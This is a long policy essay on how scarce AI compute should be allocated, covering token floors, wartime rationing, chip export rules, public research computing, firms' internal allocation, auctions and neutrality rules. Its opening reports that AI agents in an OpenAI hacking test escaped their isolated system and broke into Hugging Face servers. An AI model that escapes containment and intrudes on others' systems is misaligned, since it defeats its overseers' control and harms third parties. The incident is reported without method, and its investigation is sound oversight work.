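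In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents escaped from their isolated system and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page report on the incident. Broadband Breakfast quotes Frazier as saying that they worked unpaid, could not see all the relevant files, and relied on $400,000 of credits from OpenAI itself. He warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with tokens and GPUs can do the research needed to hold AI companies to account.

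Defenders of markets can reply that the investigators needed money more than a reserved share of compute. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, 10 billion output tokens cost $400,000, a small sum by the standards of government research budgets. With a public grant, the two organisations could have bought tokens and also paid their staff. Goodman's tax on tokens could fund such grants, and officials would not have to decide how many GPU-hours each investigation deserves.

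A grant, though, would not give investigators the right to see a company's files, and the missing files seem to have hindered this report more than any lack of tokens. A grant also would not help if the company refused to sell to its critics or if other customers had already reserved the chips. A reserved share of compute would deal with those two problems, provided that someone other than the company under investigation controlled it.

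### Who goes first while the building goes on

Data centres, power stations and chip factories take years to build. In the meantime, higher prices can shift compute between users but add little to the supply. Some work has to wait, and supporters of allocation would rather a public body decided which work that is.

The best-known precedent is the Controlled Materials Plan, which the United States used to ration metals in the Second World War. The government had first tried a priority list, in which officials rated contracts by importance, with A-1 at the top. Few officials wanted to be blamed for a late delivery, so they gave nearly every contract an A-1. Contractors passed the rating on to their suppliers. The government then added higher ratings, up to AAA. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) write in *The Paradox of Planning* that an A-1 rating had become a mere "hunting license" for materials.

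The demands also could not all be met. According to the official history *Full Tide of War*, the armed services and other agencies wanted about $60 billion of production in 1942, when planners thought $40 billion was feasible. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the navy urgently needed escort vessels.

The War Production Board, the agency in charge, announced the new plan in November 1942. It covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium, and the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) allowed officials to add others. The plan worked as follows:

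1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Navy Department, estimated how much metal its programmes needed.
2. The board compared these requests with the expected supply and cut them.
3. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed portions to their subcontractors along with their orders.
4. The mills supplied metal against the allotment numbers on those orders. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

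By August 1943 fourteen claimant agencies were receiving quarterly allotments, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). For the last quarter of that year they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, against an expected supply of 15.4 million. The board gave them about 85 per cent of what they asked for.

Admirers of the plan say it succeeded partly because it limited how much each agency could have, instead of only ranking who came first as priority ratings did. Agencies therefore had to choose among their own projects. Admirers also say that controlling a few metals was enough to steer the rest of the economy, and that the board left the details to agencies and contractors who knew the work. That delegation partly answers Hayek's objection that planners lack local knowledge. Munitions output rose from just over $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. Eliot Janeway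 wrote in a 1951 book that the plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower".

A similar plan for compute would give blocks of GPU-hours to, say, a health ministry and a science agency, which would divide them among hospitals and laboratories. It would be easier to run in one respect, because a data centre can meter GPU-hours directly, so nobody has to track ration tickets through a chain of subcontractors.

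### Whether the wartime plan deserves the credit

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to explain the increase. Janeway relied on annual figures, but monthly figures show that munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Copper production had peaked in June, and aluminium followed in October. In the third quarter, the agencies passed on only about 93 per cent of the carbon steel that the board had allotted them, which suggests that the ration was no longer very tight. Statistical tests found no sign that the plan had made munitions output grow faster.

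Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to a gold rush instead. The government offered high prices, businesses and workers hurried to earn them, and new factories took time to start producing. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942. This resembles Altman's view of how to get more compute, except that in 1942 the government was the main customer, financed many of the factories and put military goods ahead of consumer goods. The episode is evidence against one rationing scheme, but it does not show that an unregulated market would have armed the country as quickly.

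The plan took eight months to go from announcement to full operation, partly because few people who understood materials control would move to Washington. If rationing compute took as long to set up, the shortage could ease in the meantime, and there were already reports of unsold servers in November 2026. The plan also missed some bottlenecks. As *Full Tide of War* concedes, shipyards could have plenty of steel and still lack valves or motors. A planner who allocated GPUs could likewise find that electricity was the constraint.

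Rules set before a shortage begins look more promising. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied the materials shortages of 1973 and early 1974 and found that defence contractors had suffered less than others because they already had priority ratings. It recommended that Congress consider extending these ratings to civilian programmes of vital national interest, such as energy development. The ratings did not increase the supply of steel, so other customers presumably waited longer.

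Officials had also revived the Controlled Materials Plan during the Korean War, but only for defence production. Time reported that civilian manufacturers had to scramble for whatever metal was left. The revived plan reserved a share for defence and left the rest to the market, which is closer to what most supporters of allocation want for compute than the original Second World War plan was.

The usual market objection is that allocating compute by means other than price weakens the incentive to build more. The Future of Freedom Foundation, an American libertarian group, complains that non-price schemes treat goods "like manna from heaven". That objection hardly applies to a government that buys its share at the market rate, especially if it signs the contract before the data centre is built. Econlib objects instead to the delay, blaming American states for slowing the rollout of COVID-19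 vaccines while they argued over fair distribution.

### Uses to restrict at any price

The remaining argument for allocation applies even if compute is plentiful. In Weitzman's model, a high bid is at least partly a sign of need. But if a criminal group outbids a hospital for compute that it would use to attack banks, its bid reflects only how much it expects to steal. Cheaper compute would make the attack easier to afford, so flooding the market could make this problem worse.

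An economist might prefer to tax each dangerous job by the harm it is expected to cause. Suppose a job has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, and a tax of that amount would stop the job unless it was worth more than that to the buyer. Making the buyer liable for any damage works less well, because a company can't lose more than its assets. If it has $50 million, the risk costs it only $5,000 on average, which is far too little to make it careful.

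The tax avoids this problem because the buyer pays in advance, but somebody has to estimate the risk, and an official who knew that a customer meant to attack a bank would refuse the sale rather than tax it. Even where the risk is less obvious, a limit may be safer than a tax. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that limits work better when a small excess could do disproportionate harm, since nobody can be sure how much use a given tax will prevent.

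A better reply from market advocates is that governments should restrict dangerous acts rather than compute. Attacking a bank is already a crime, however many GPUs the attacker has. Such laws are enough when the police can catch offenders and the damage is bearable. When the damage could be very large, governments have reason to act earlier, and some people think controlling compute is a convenient way to do so because chips are easier to count than intentions are to detect.

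Acting earlier doesn't have to mean rationing anyone else. For example, OpenAI vets the customers for its cybersecurity model and sells its ordinary models to almost anybody. But vetting customers doesn't cover the dangerous experiments that AI companies run themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own test, so no check on outside buyers would have stopped them.

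## How planned allocation of computing has worked in practice

Altman's claim that central planning decisions "almost always go badly" can be tested against the history of computing, because people have been dividing scarce machine time since the 1960s. Universities have auctioned it, panels of scientists have awarded it, and the US government has tried to limit how many AI chips each country could buy. AI companies also plan centrally when they divide chips among their own staff.

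### Country caps on AI chips

The most ambitious plan so far was an American export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave its reasons in the Federal Register. Officials feared that advanced models would help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. They also expected large benefits from these models in trusted hands, so they wanted to control the spread of chips without stopping it.

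The rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy with few restrictions, while China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Every other country got a cap, which BIS expressed in "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. A country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The cap did not depend on population, so India and Iceland had the same limit. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States.

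Some chips did not count towards the cap. Companies that passed a security review received their own allocations, which BIS counted separately, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Small orders were also exempt. The text of the rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. This spared universities and hospitals a lot of paperwork, but ten firms that each used the full allowance for three years would have imported 51,000 H100s, more than the whole national cap. Officials would have had trouble telling from the order forms whether such firms were independent or fronts for one buyer.

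Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, objecting that it burdened companies and offended dozens of countries it had placed in a second tier. BIS told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Commerce did not formally repeal the rule until late 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

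The caps never took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have kept chips away from China or held back hospitals in India. The plan failed politically. It burdened Nvidia and dozens of governments at once, and the administration that wrote it left office before anyone had to comply.

### Licences in place of caps

The replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026, has no national quotas. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a long list of countries. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the list because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant"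 compute to Chinese companies, since a company in Shanghai can rent a server in Malaysia without importing any chips.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. When a government starts deciding who gets chips, several parts of it may want a say.

Licensing can take account of facts that a uniform cap ignores, but it gives officials more discretion. A related scheme, the American AI Exports Program, gives them even more. It promotes packages of American AI technology abroad, and the government chooses which ones. CyberScoop reports that senior officials will decide according to the "national interest", without ranking the proposals or using a scoring formula. Applicants who cannot calculate their score have good reason to hire lobbyists. The American Action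 Forum's warning about cronies therefore applies more strongly here than to the Diffusion Rule, because a foreign trade ministry could at least check that rule's arithmetic.

Both caps and licences also encourage smuggling, because an AI chip is small and worth tens of thousands of dollars. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range is a problem for a planner. EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) that in November 2026 members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore.

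### Supercomputers and public GPUs for researchers

Scientists have shared government supercomputers under planned allocation for decades. The US Department of Energy awards up to 60 per cent of the time on its largest machines through a yearly competition called INCITE. Outside scientists judge whether a project is worth doing, and staff at the computing centres check whether its software will run well on the machine. The centres can take back hours from projects that leave too many unused.

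The main drawback is delay. Applications close around June and the winners start in January, so a researcher who has an idea in July may wait 18 months for a large award. The centres reserve some time for their directors to give out at short notice, which helps with smaller jobs. ACCESS, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme, matches scrutiny to the size of the request. Small allocations require a short abstract, while a panel reviews the largest requests twice a year. Researchers receive credits that they can exchange for time on different machines, so the panel does not have to decide where each job runs.

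The main problem with the newer public programmes for AI has been their small size. In January 2024 the NSF and its partners started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American academics time on federal machines and credits donated by technology companies. Its first round of awards, in May 2024, supported 35 projects. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, and the pilot began with a small fraction of that. The donated credits also make some researchers depend on companies they may want to study, as METR and Redwood Research did when they used OpenAI's credits to investigate OpenAI.

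Britain's AI Research Resource relies mainly on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which opened fully in July 2025. The government plans to expand the national resource twentyfold by 2030. An official action plan recommended letting programme directors choose ambitious projects themselves, partly to avoid slow committees. But directors can only allocate machines that the Treasury has paid for, and government funding has been inconsistent. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and ten months later it promised up to £750 million for the Edinburgh machine.

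India's government rents computing capacity from private data centres rather than building its own. Under the IndiaAI Mission it invited data centres to bid, approved those that matched the lowest prices, and paid up to 40 per cent of the bill for start-ups, researchers and students. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 GPUs at an average of around 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. Officials still choose the largest beneficiaries. They awarded 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam, a start-up building models for Indian languages, and in February 2026 the company presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models are a real result, but nobody can tell what lower-ranked applicants would have built with the same GPUs.

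These programmes have far less computing power than the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s in 2025. Isambard-AI has about 0.3 per cent as many chips, and India's entire scheme about 2 per cent. A poor allocation decision therefore does little damage, and rejected applicants can still rent chips elsewhere. The programmes' good record is weak evidence of how a government would manage most of a country's compute.

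### China's idle data centres

China tried planning on a much larger scale, but it mainly planned construction. Local governments encouraged AI data centres with cheap land, cheap electricity and subsidies, and developers announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

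Local officials wanted visible investment and got it, but many of the builders had little experience with AI. They put data centres in remote provinces, where electricity was cheap, expecting customers who wanted to train models and would not mind the distance. Demand then moved towards inference, which works better close to users, and the release of good free models gave many companies less reason to train their own. The subsidies also attracted investors with little interest in computing, some of whom resold the cheap electricity.

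Reuters reported in July 2025 that the centres were running at perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and that Beijing was planning a national network through which they could sell the surplus. Demand was growing, and Chinese officials put the country's daily use at more than 30 trillion tokens by mid-2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. But much of that growth was in inference, which the remote centres had not been built for.

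This case counts against planners, but it doesn't help Altman's argument much. China had, in effect, flooded a market, and prices fell as he would expect, but it ended up with a surplus of the wrong kind of compute in the wrong places. Someone who wants governments to assign a fifth of existing GPU-hours to hospitals could fairly reply that China's mistake was to build without asking who would use it.

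### Auctions of computer time

An organisation can also use prices to plan. *A futures market in computer time* (1968) describes an auction for time on a shared computer, which Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics, ran at Harvard in the 1960s. Users received budgets in an artificial currency called yen, with larger budgets for more important projects. They wrote bids for particular hours on a public chart, and a higher bid displaced a lower one. Once the hour had passed, users got their yen back to bid again. This avoided the monthly rush to use up an allowance before it expires.

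Google tried something similar around 2009 with a far larger system, which Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, describe in detail. Google had been setting each engineering team's quota by hand, at a fixed internal price, so some groups of servers were overcrowded while others had room to spare. The new market gave teams "budget dollars" to trade for processors, memory and disk space. Google set a starting price for each resource by multiplying its cost by a factor that rose with use. One of the formulas it tried was

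starting price = cost ÷ (1.5 − u)

where u is the share of the resource already in use. At half capacity a team paid the cost. At 90 per cent it paid 1.67 times the cost, and at 20 per cent only 0.77 times.

Teams then bid for bundles of resources, since a processor in Oregon is not much use with memory in Belgium. A program kept raising the price of each resource that had more demand than supply, until none did. All winners paid the same price per unit of a given resource. With about 100 bidders and 100 kinds of resource, the calculation took a few minutes.

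After six auctions, several large teams had sold their space in crowded locations and moved to emptier ones. Others paid heavily to stay because rebuilding their software for another location would have cost more. The bids revealed this kind of local knowledge, which Hayek thought planners lacked. But some teams bought cheaply in one auction to sell at a profit in the next, and Google redesigned its budgeting partly to discourage hoarding. Stokely and colleagues, who built the system, found that the servers were better used but did not quantify the savings.

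Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, observed that researchers revived the idea of using markets to allocate computing resources every few years, but it had not caught on in practice. The usual alternatives are not very good either. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out that having an administrator set priorities is slow and prone to error, while users who set their own all ask for the highest. Contractors in the Second World War had the same trouble with A-1 ratings.

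Harvard and Google both still needed a planner to decide the size of each budget. People then chose when and where to use the machines based on the prices, and they knew much more about that choice than the planner did.

### How AI companies divide their chips

Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, later had a market too, in which each researcher received credits to buy chip time at a price that moved with demand. Some researchers pooled their credits or borrowed those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure, and researchers now find it easier to get chips for work that might improve Gemini, Google's main model. These details come from *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by The Star.

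The new arrangement can move a lot of compute quickly, but this can set back the people who were using it. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months to make room for a large training run, and a number of researchers gave up their work. Andrew Dai wanted to improve how models understand images, concluded he would never get enough chips for it, and left to found a company. Anna Goldie left even though Google offered her more compute to stay. She told Bloomberg that she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

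Even the most prominent researchers can lose out. In *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 9 October 2026, Clark, Woo and colleagues reported that Google had cut the compute of a team led by Noam Shazeer, whom it had paid $2.7 billion to bring back two years earlier, and had given priority to another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Many outlets repeated the story. One retelling, 华尔街见闻's *硅谷AI现状*, adds that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move compute to projects he favours. If so, researchers at Google need support from senior figures as well as a good proposal.

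Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, spends an hour each week reviewing how much compute each team uses, according to ARPU. Google allocates compute to DeepMind's research first, then plans for its other businesses, including the cloud division that rents chips to customers. In an interview covered in EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), Pichai called this "forgoing short-term revenues", but he did not say how much revenue. Selling to the highest bidder would presumably have given more of the chips to cloud customers. Google overrides the market because it expects the research to be worth more later, and a science ministry would justify central allocation in roughly the same way.

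Brockman said in October 2025 that Altman and Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, decided how to split the company's compute between research and products. Research leaders divided their own share. Epoch AI estimates that research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and a larger share the year before.

Safety research has fared badly under this system. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its Superalignment team, which was working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team never received close to that amount, according to six people who spoke to Fortune (2024).

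They agreed on most points but not on what the promise had meant, because nobody had told the team whether it would get 5 per cent a year or most of the total at the end. Leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra GPUs between quarterly budget meetings. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

Even if kept in full, OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured" by 2023 would soon have been a small share of its total. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute in 2023 at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s. If that is roughly what "secured" meant, the promise covered about 20,600, or 1.2 per cent of what the company had two years later. Commitments to reserve compute for safety or for hospitals should therefore specify a share of the total as it grows, with the dates written down.

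### Why companies plan at all

Companies that publicly praise markets allocate their own chips by command. The economist Ronald Coase gave the standard explanation for this in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). He argued that although prices can coordinate production, firms in which managers direct the work exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out the price, negotiate, and write contracts about a future that neither side can foresee. An employer avoids much of this by making one broad contract with each employee and deciding the details later. Managers make more mistakes as a firm grows, so it stops growing when organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

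Suppose a company needs 20,000 GPUs for a three-month training run, and 400 researchers each hold the rights to 50 of them. In a market, the company would have to buy out all 400, and the last few could demand a very high price because the run could not start without their GPUs. A director can reassign the chips with one memo. This difference may be why Google's leaders moved away from the credit system as their models grew, though they have not said so.

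Coase's theory also suggests that firms will plan less when the outside market offers better terms. Harvard's Computing Center lost $1.6 million over seven years, gave up its machines in 1971 and bought computing from remote suppliers. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue from these rentals, and Elon Musk has told engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired. He can use the rent to work out what each internal project costs. A government that held all the compute would have no such price to use, which is the problem Mises saw in central planning.

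A company can therefore plan internally and favour markets externally without being hypocritical. But Altman's claim that planning almost always goes badly is too broad, because it implies that OpenAI would do better to auction its GPUs to its own staff. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that planning tends to go badly when the planner is far from the work and the people affected have no alternative. Dai, Goldie and Shazeer could all leave Google, but a country under an American chip cap had few other places to buy chips.

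### What the better cases had in common

Planners need information they can check, which is harder to get when they are far from the work. A supercomputing centre can test an applicant's software before awarding computing time. BIS could count the chips in a shipment but could not easily tell who would be renting them a year later, and it has now had to write a second rule about who rents them.

The planner's own interests also matter. Scientists who review proposals have friends and rivals, but they usually don't profit from the machine. The leaders who turned down the Superalignment team's requests were also responsible for products that needed the same GPUs. A government might be more impartial between safety research and products, but less so when an applicant is a large employer in a minister's constituency.

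Planners can allow resale if they only want the machines used well, but if they care who uses them, they have to pay for inspectors. Google wanted its teams to trade, because a team that sold its place in a crowded cluster made room for one that needed it more. Under India's scheme, GPUs cost 75 cents an hour, compared with several dollars at some commercial providers, so a start-up could make more money by reselling its hours than by using them. Resale also defeats the purpose of an export control if it goes to a buyer the control is meant to exclude.

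All of these planners made mistakes, and the better ones could correct them easily. Google ran another auction, and the Department of Energy's centres take back unused hours. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for about 18 months after the government stopped defending it. Decisions about construction are the hardest to reverse, whoever makes them. Pichai says that Google's supply in 2026 reflects choices he made in 2024. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to pass them on. Those start-ups misjudged demand, as China's local officials did, but they can sublet the servers to anyone who wants them, and the loss falls mostly on their own investors.

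## Guaranteed shares, vouchers and auctions

At Harvard and Google, people bid for machines with budgets assigned to them. Several recent proposals would apply a similar system to a whole country, keeping prices but changing who can afford them. Other proposals would require the seller to auction its compute or serve competing customers on equal terms.

### A minimum for everybody

The best-known voucher plan is Kevin Frazier's token floor, a publicly funded minimum amount of AI use for every American. Congress would create an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from government-certified AI companies. Each person would receive a monthly allotment of tokens to spend on any certified company's model, for any purpose.

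Frazier imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer has used AI to draft an eviction notice and her insurer has used it to deny a claim, while the free chatbot she uses stops after five exchanges. With the floor, she could get legal help from one company's model and a business plan from another's.

Frazier suggests paying for it with either a charge on the revenue of the largest model developers or money from the Universal Service Fund, which already supports broadband access. The charge would fall on AI companies and probably, through higher prices, on their paying customers. Redirecting the existing fund would leave less for broadband, which people need to use the tokens.

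A tax on tokens could also fund a guaranteed minimum allocation of tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that Bill Gates wants such a tax because governments will need revenue if fewer people work and pay income tax. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10 per cent. If the revenue funded the guaranteed minimum, heavy users would subsidise light ones, much as economic models of redistribution tend to recommend.

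### What a floor would cost

Frazier doesn't say how many tokens people should get. Suppose 340 million Americans each receive 5 million tokens a month and use them all. The total is

340 million people × 5 million tokens × 12 months = 20.4 quadrillion tokens a year

and the cost depends on the price the Treasury pays:

| Price per million tokens | Cost per person per month | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
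| $0.20 | $1 | $4.1 billion |
| $2 | $10 | $40.8 billion |
| $20 | $100 | $408 billion |

The total is proportional to the price, so the choice of model affects it as much as the size of the allotment does. All three prices are assumptions, but the range is realistic. OpenAI charges $0.20 per million tokens that GPT-5.6 Luna reads, and GPT-6.2 Astra would average $20 per million for a customer who had it write three tokens for every five it read.

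A modest tax would cover only the cheapest version. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) puts payments for access to AI models at over $37 billion in 2025. A 10 per cent tax on that would have raised $3.7 billion, or about 91 cents a month for each American. At $0.20 per million tokens, that would buy each person about 4.5 million tokens a month.

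Altman wrote in his 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. If that continues, the $40.8 billion floor will cost $4.1 billion a year later. A government might reasonably wait, although Maria would lose her case in the meantime.

OpenAI itself supports only a basic minimum. In Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, which sets out OpenAI's "Right to AI", the company calls for useful free tools to be widely available, but not for open access to the most advanced systems. A basic model may explain an eviction notice well but still be much less capable than the model the landlord's lawyer uses.

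### Altman's slice of compute

Altman has also suggested giving compute away. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, he wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everybody would get a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, then a hypothetical model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. He presented this as a form of ownership, saying "You own like part of the productivity," as quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

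Altman was more tentative in *Three Observations*. He was open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but thought that relentlessly driving down the cost of intelligence might achieve the same thing. He thus treated a guaranteed share as a possible supplement to flooding the market.

He later mentioned a figure of one trillion tokens for each person in the world, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. At $0.20 per million tokens, that would cost $200,000 per person, or $1.6 quadrillion for eight billion people. No government could buy this at current prices, so the idea makes sense only as a claim on a much larger future supply.

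By April 2026, Altman no longer believed in basic income as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now preferred collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else", Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. The choice between compute and equities matters because, if tokens become very cheap, a fixed number of them will be worth very little, while a shareholder may still profit from the volume sold.

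Altman does not say in these remarks who would pay or who would set the amount. Frazier says universal basic compute is worth exploring but objects that it would give one private company too much control. Weeks makes a similar point about private safety nets in general, and would rather legislatures redistribute money through progressive taxes.

### Zuckerberg's auction

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed another scheme in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). Meta would offer free versions of its AI to billions of people, and anyone who wanted more compute would buy it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Zuckerberg says the auction would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". Unlike Altman, he expects that using compute for one thing will always mean giving up another, because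 compute will remain finite however intelligent AI becomes.

PPC Land notes that Zuckerberg does not say how the auction would work. One common design raises the price until buyers want no more than is available, then charges every winner that price. Suppose the trading firm, software company, laboratory and clinic from the earlier examples bid for 100 of Meta's GPU-hours, with the same limits of $12, $8, $5 and $2 an hour. The price stops at about $5, when the laboratory drops out. This is the lowest price that clears the market, so in that sense Zuckerberg could keep his promise.

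But Meta would also decide how many hours to offer. If an hour costs $3 to produce and Meta sells 100 hours at $5, it makes a profit of $200. If it offers 150 hours and accepts any price that covers its costs, the laboratory gets its hours too, but the price falls to $3 and Meta makes no profit. An auctioneer that owns the goods has a reason to hold some back, and Meta would have other uses for the compute, including training its own models. The auction would be more convincing if an independent body ran it, or if competing companies sold into the same one.

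Bids reflect income as well as need, which weakens Zuckerberg's claim about value. Weitzman identified this problem with prices generally. Daly makes the same objection and adds that billions of people would depend on one company's infrastructure, rules and devices. The free tier would help people who cannot bid, but Meta would set its size and could shrink it in a shortage. Frazier replies that an auction "is not the same thing as a guaranteed resource".

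Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, proposes that the government require companies that build large data centres to set aside "civic compute credits" for non-profit groups, local governments and schools to use as they like. She compares this with the rule that American cable companies provide channels for public and educational use. She also wants companies to disclose how much compute they control, who receives it and on what terms.

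The builder would pay for the credits at first. If it had to give away a tenth of its hours, the other nine-tenths would have to cover the whole cost, which would raise the break-even price from $3 to $3.33 an hour. That would discourage some building, though much less than a price cap would.

### Equal treatment by model providers

A customer with money still can't buy from a seller that refuses to serve them. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) describe in *AI Neutrality* how this happened to Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025, news reports said OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off access to some Claude models. A spokesperson said Anthropic was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", and one of its co-founders said it would be odd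 to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code.

Asad Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, want to bar model providers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality of service. They would also bar providers from using customers' data to copy those customers' products. A fuller version by Ramzanali and Rajan would require providers to treat "similarly situated" customers alike and would cover the provider's own applications too. Providers could still refuse service because of crime, fraud, security risks or the AI efforts of hostile countries.

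The rule would not change most pricing. OpenAI could keep charging double for Fast mode as long as competitors could buy it on the same terms. If capacity ran short, it could slow down everyone on the standard tier, but not just the start-ups that competed with its own products. Taxpayers would pay little beyond the cost of enforcement. The clinic with $2 an hour would gain nothing, because sellers are already willing to serve it and it lacks the money to pay them.

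A regulator or court could find it difficult to decide which customers are similar. A provider with too little capacity might sensibly favour a customer likely to stay for years over one about to join a competitor, but it might also use the shortage as an excuse for discriminating. Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have protected Windsurf, but Anthropic could have argued that a start-up about to be owned by OpenAI was not similar to an independent one.

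Some experts think competition already deals with the problem, because a provider that abuses a temporary lead will lose customers to the next good model. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even a few months of dominance can ruin a start-up. Windsurf's experience gives some support to both views. It offered models from several companies and survived, but some of its frustrated users left. Ramzanali and Wheeler anticipated a similar conflict of interest in May 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, signalled that it would probably buy Cursor, another coding tool that let users choose among many models.

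Ramzanali and Rajan think Congress is the most direct route. A rule from the Federal Trade Commission would face lawsuits, antitrust cases would take years and deal with one company at a time, and companies have little reason to bind themselves. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already forbids this kind of discrimination by large platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

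### How food banks bid with artificial money

The best-tested mixture of planning and markets is that of Feeding America, a charity that supplies donated food to about 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it allocated the food through a queue. It measured each food bank's need mainly by the number of poor people in its area, then offered the next truckload to the one that had received least relative to its need. That food bank had four to six hours to accept. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, found that the queue met its target almost exactly, since a food bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more food.

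Feeding America often offered food banks the wrong food. It supplied only about a quarter of what they received and knew little about the rest, so it once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, joined a committee of food bank directors, staff and academics to design a new allocation system. One director, John Arnold, told him that he was a socialist and that this was why he ran a food bank.

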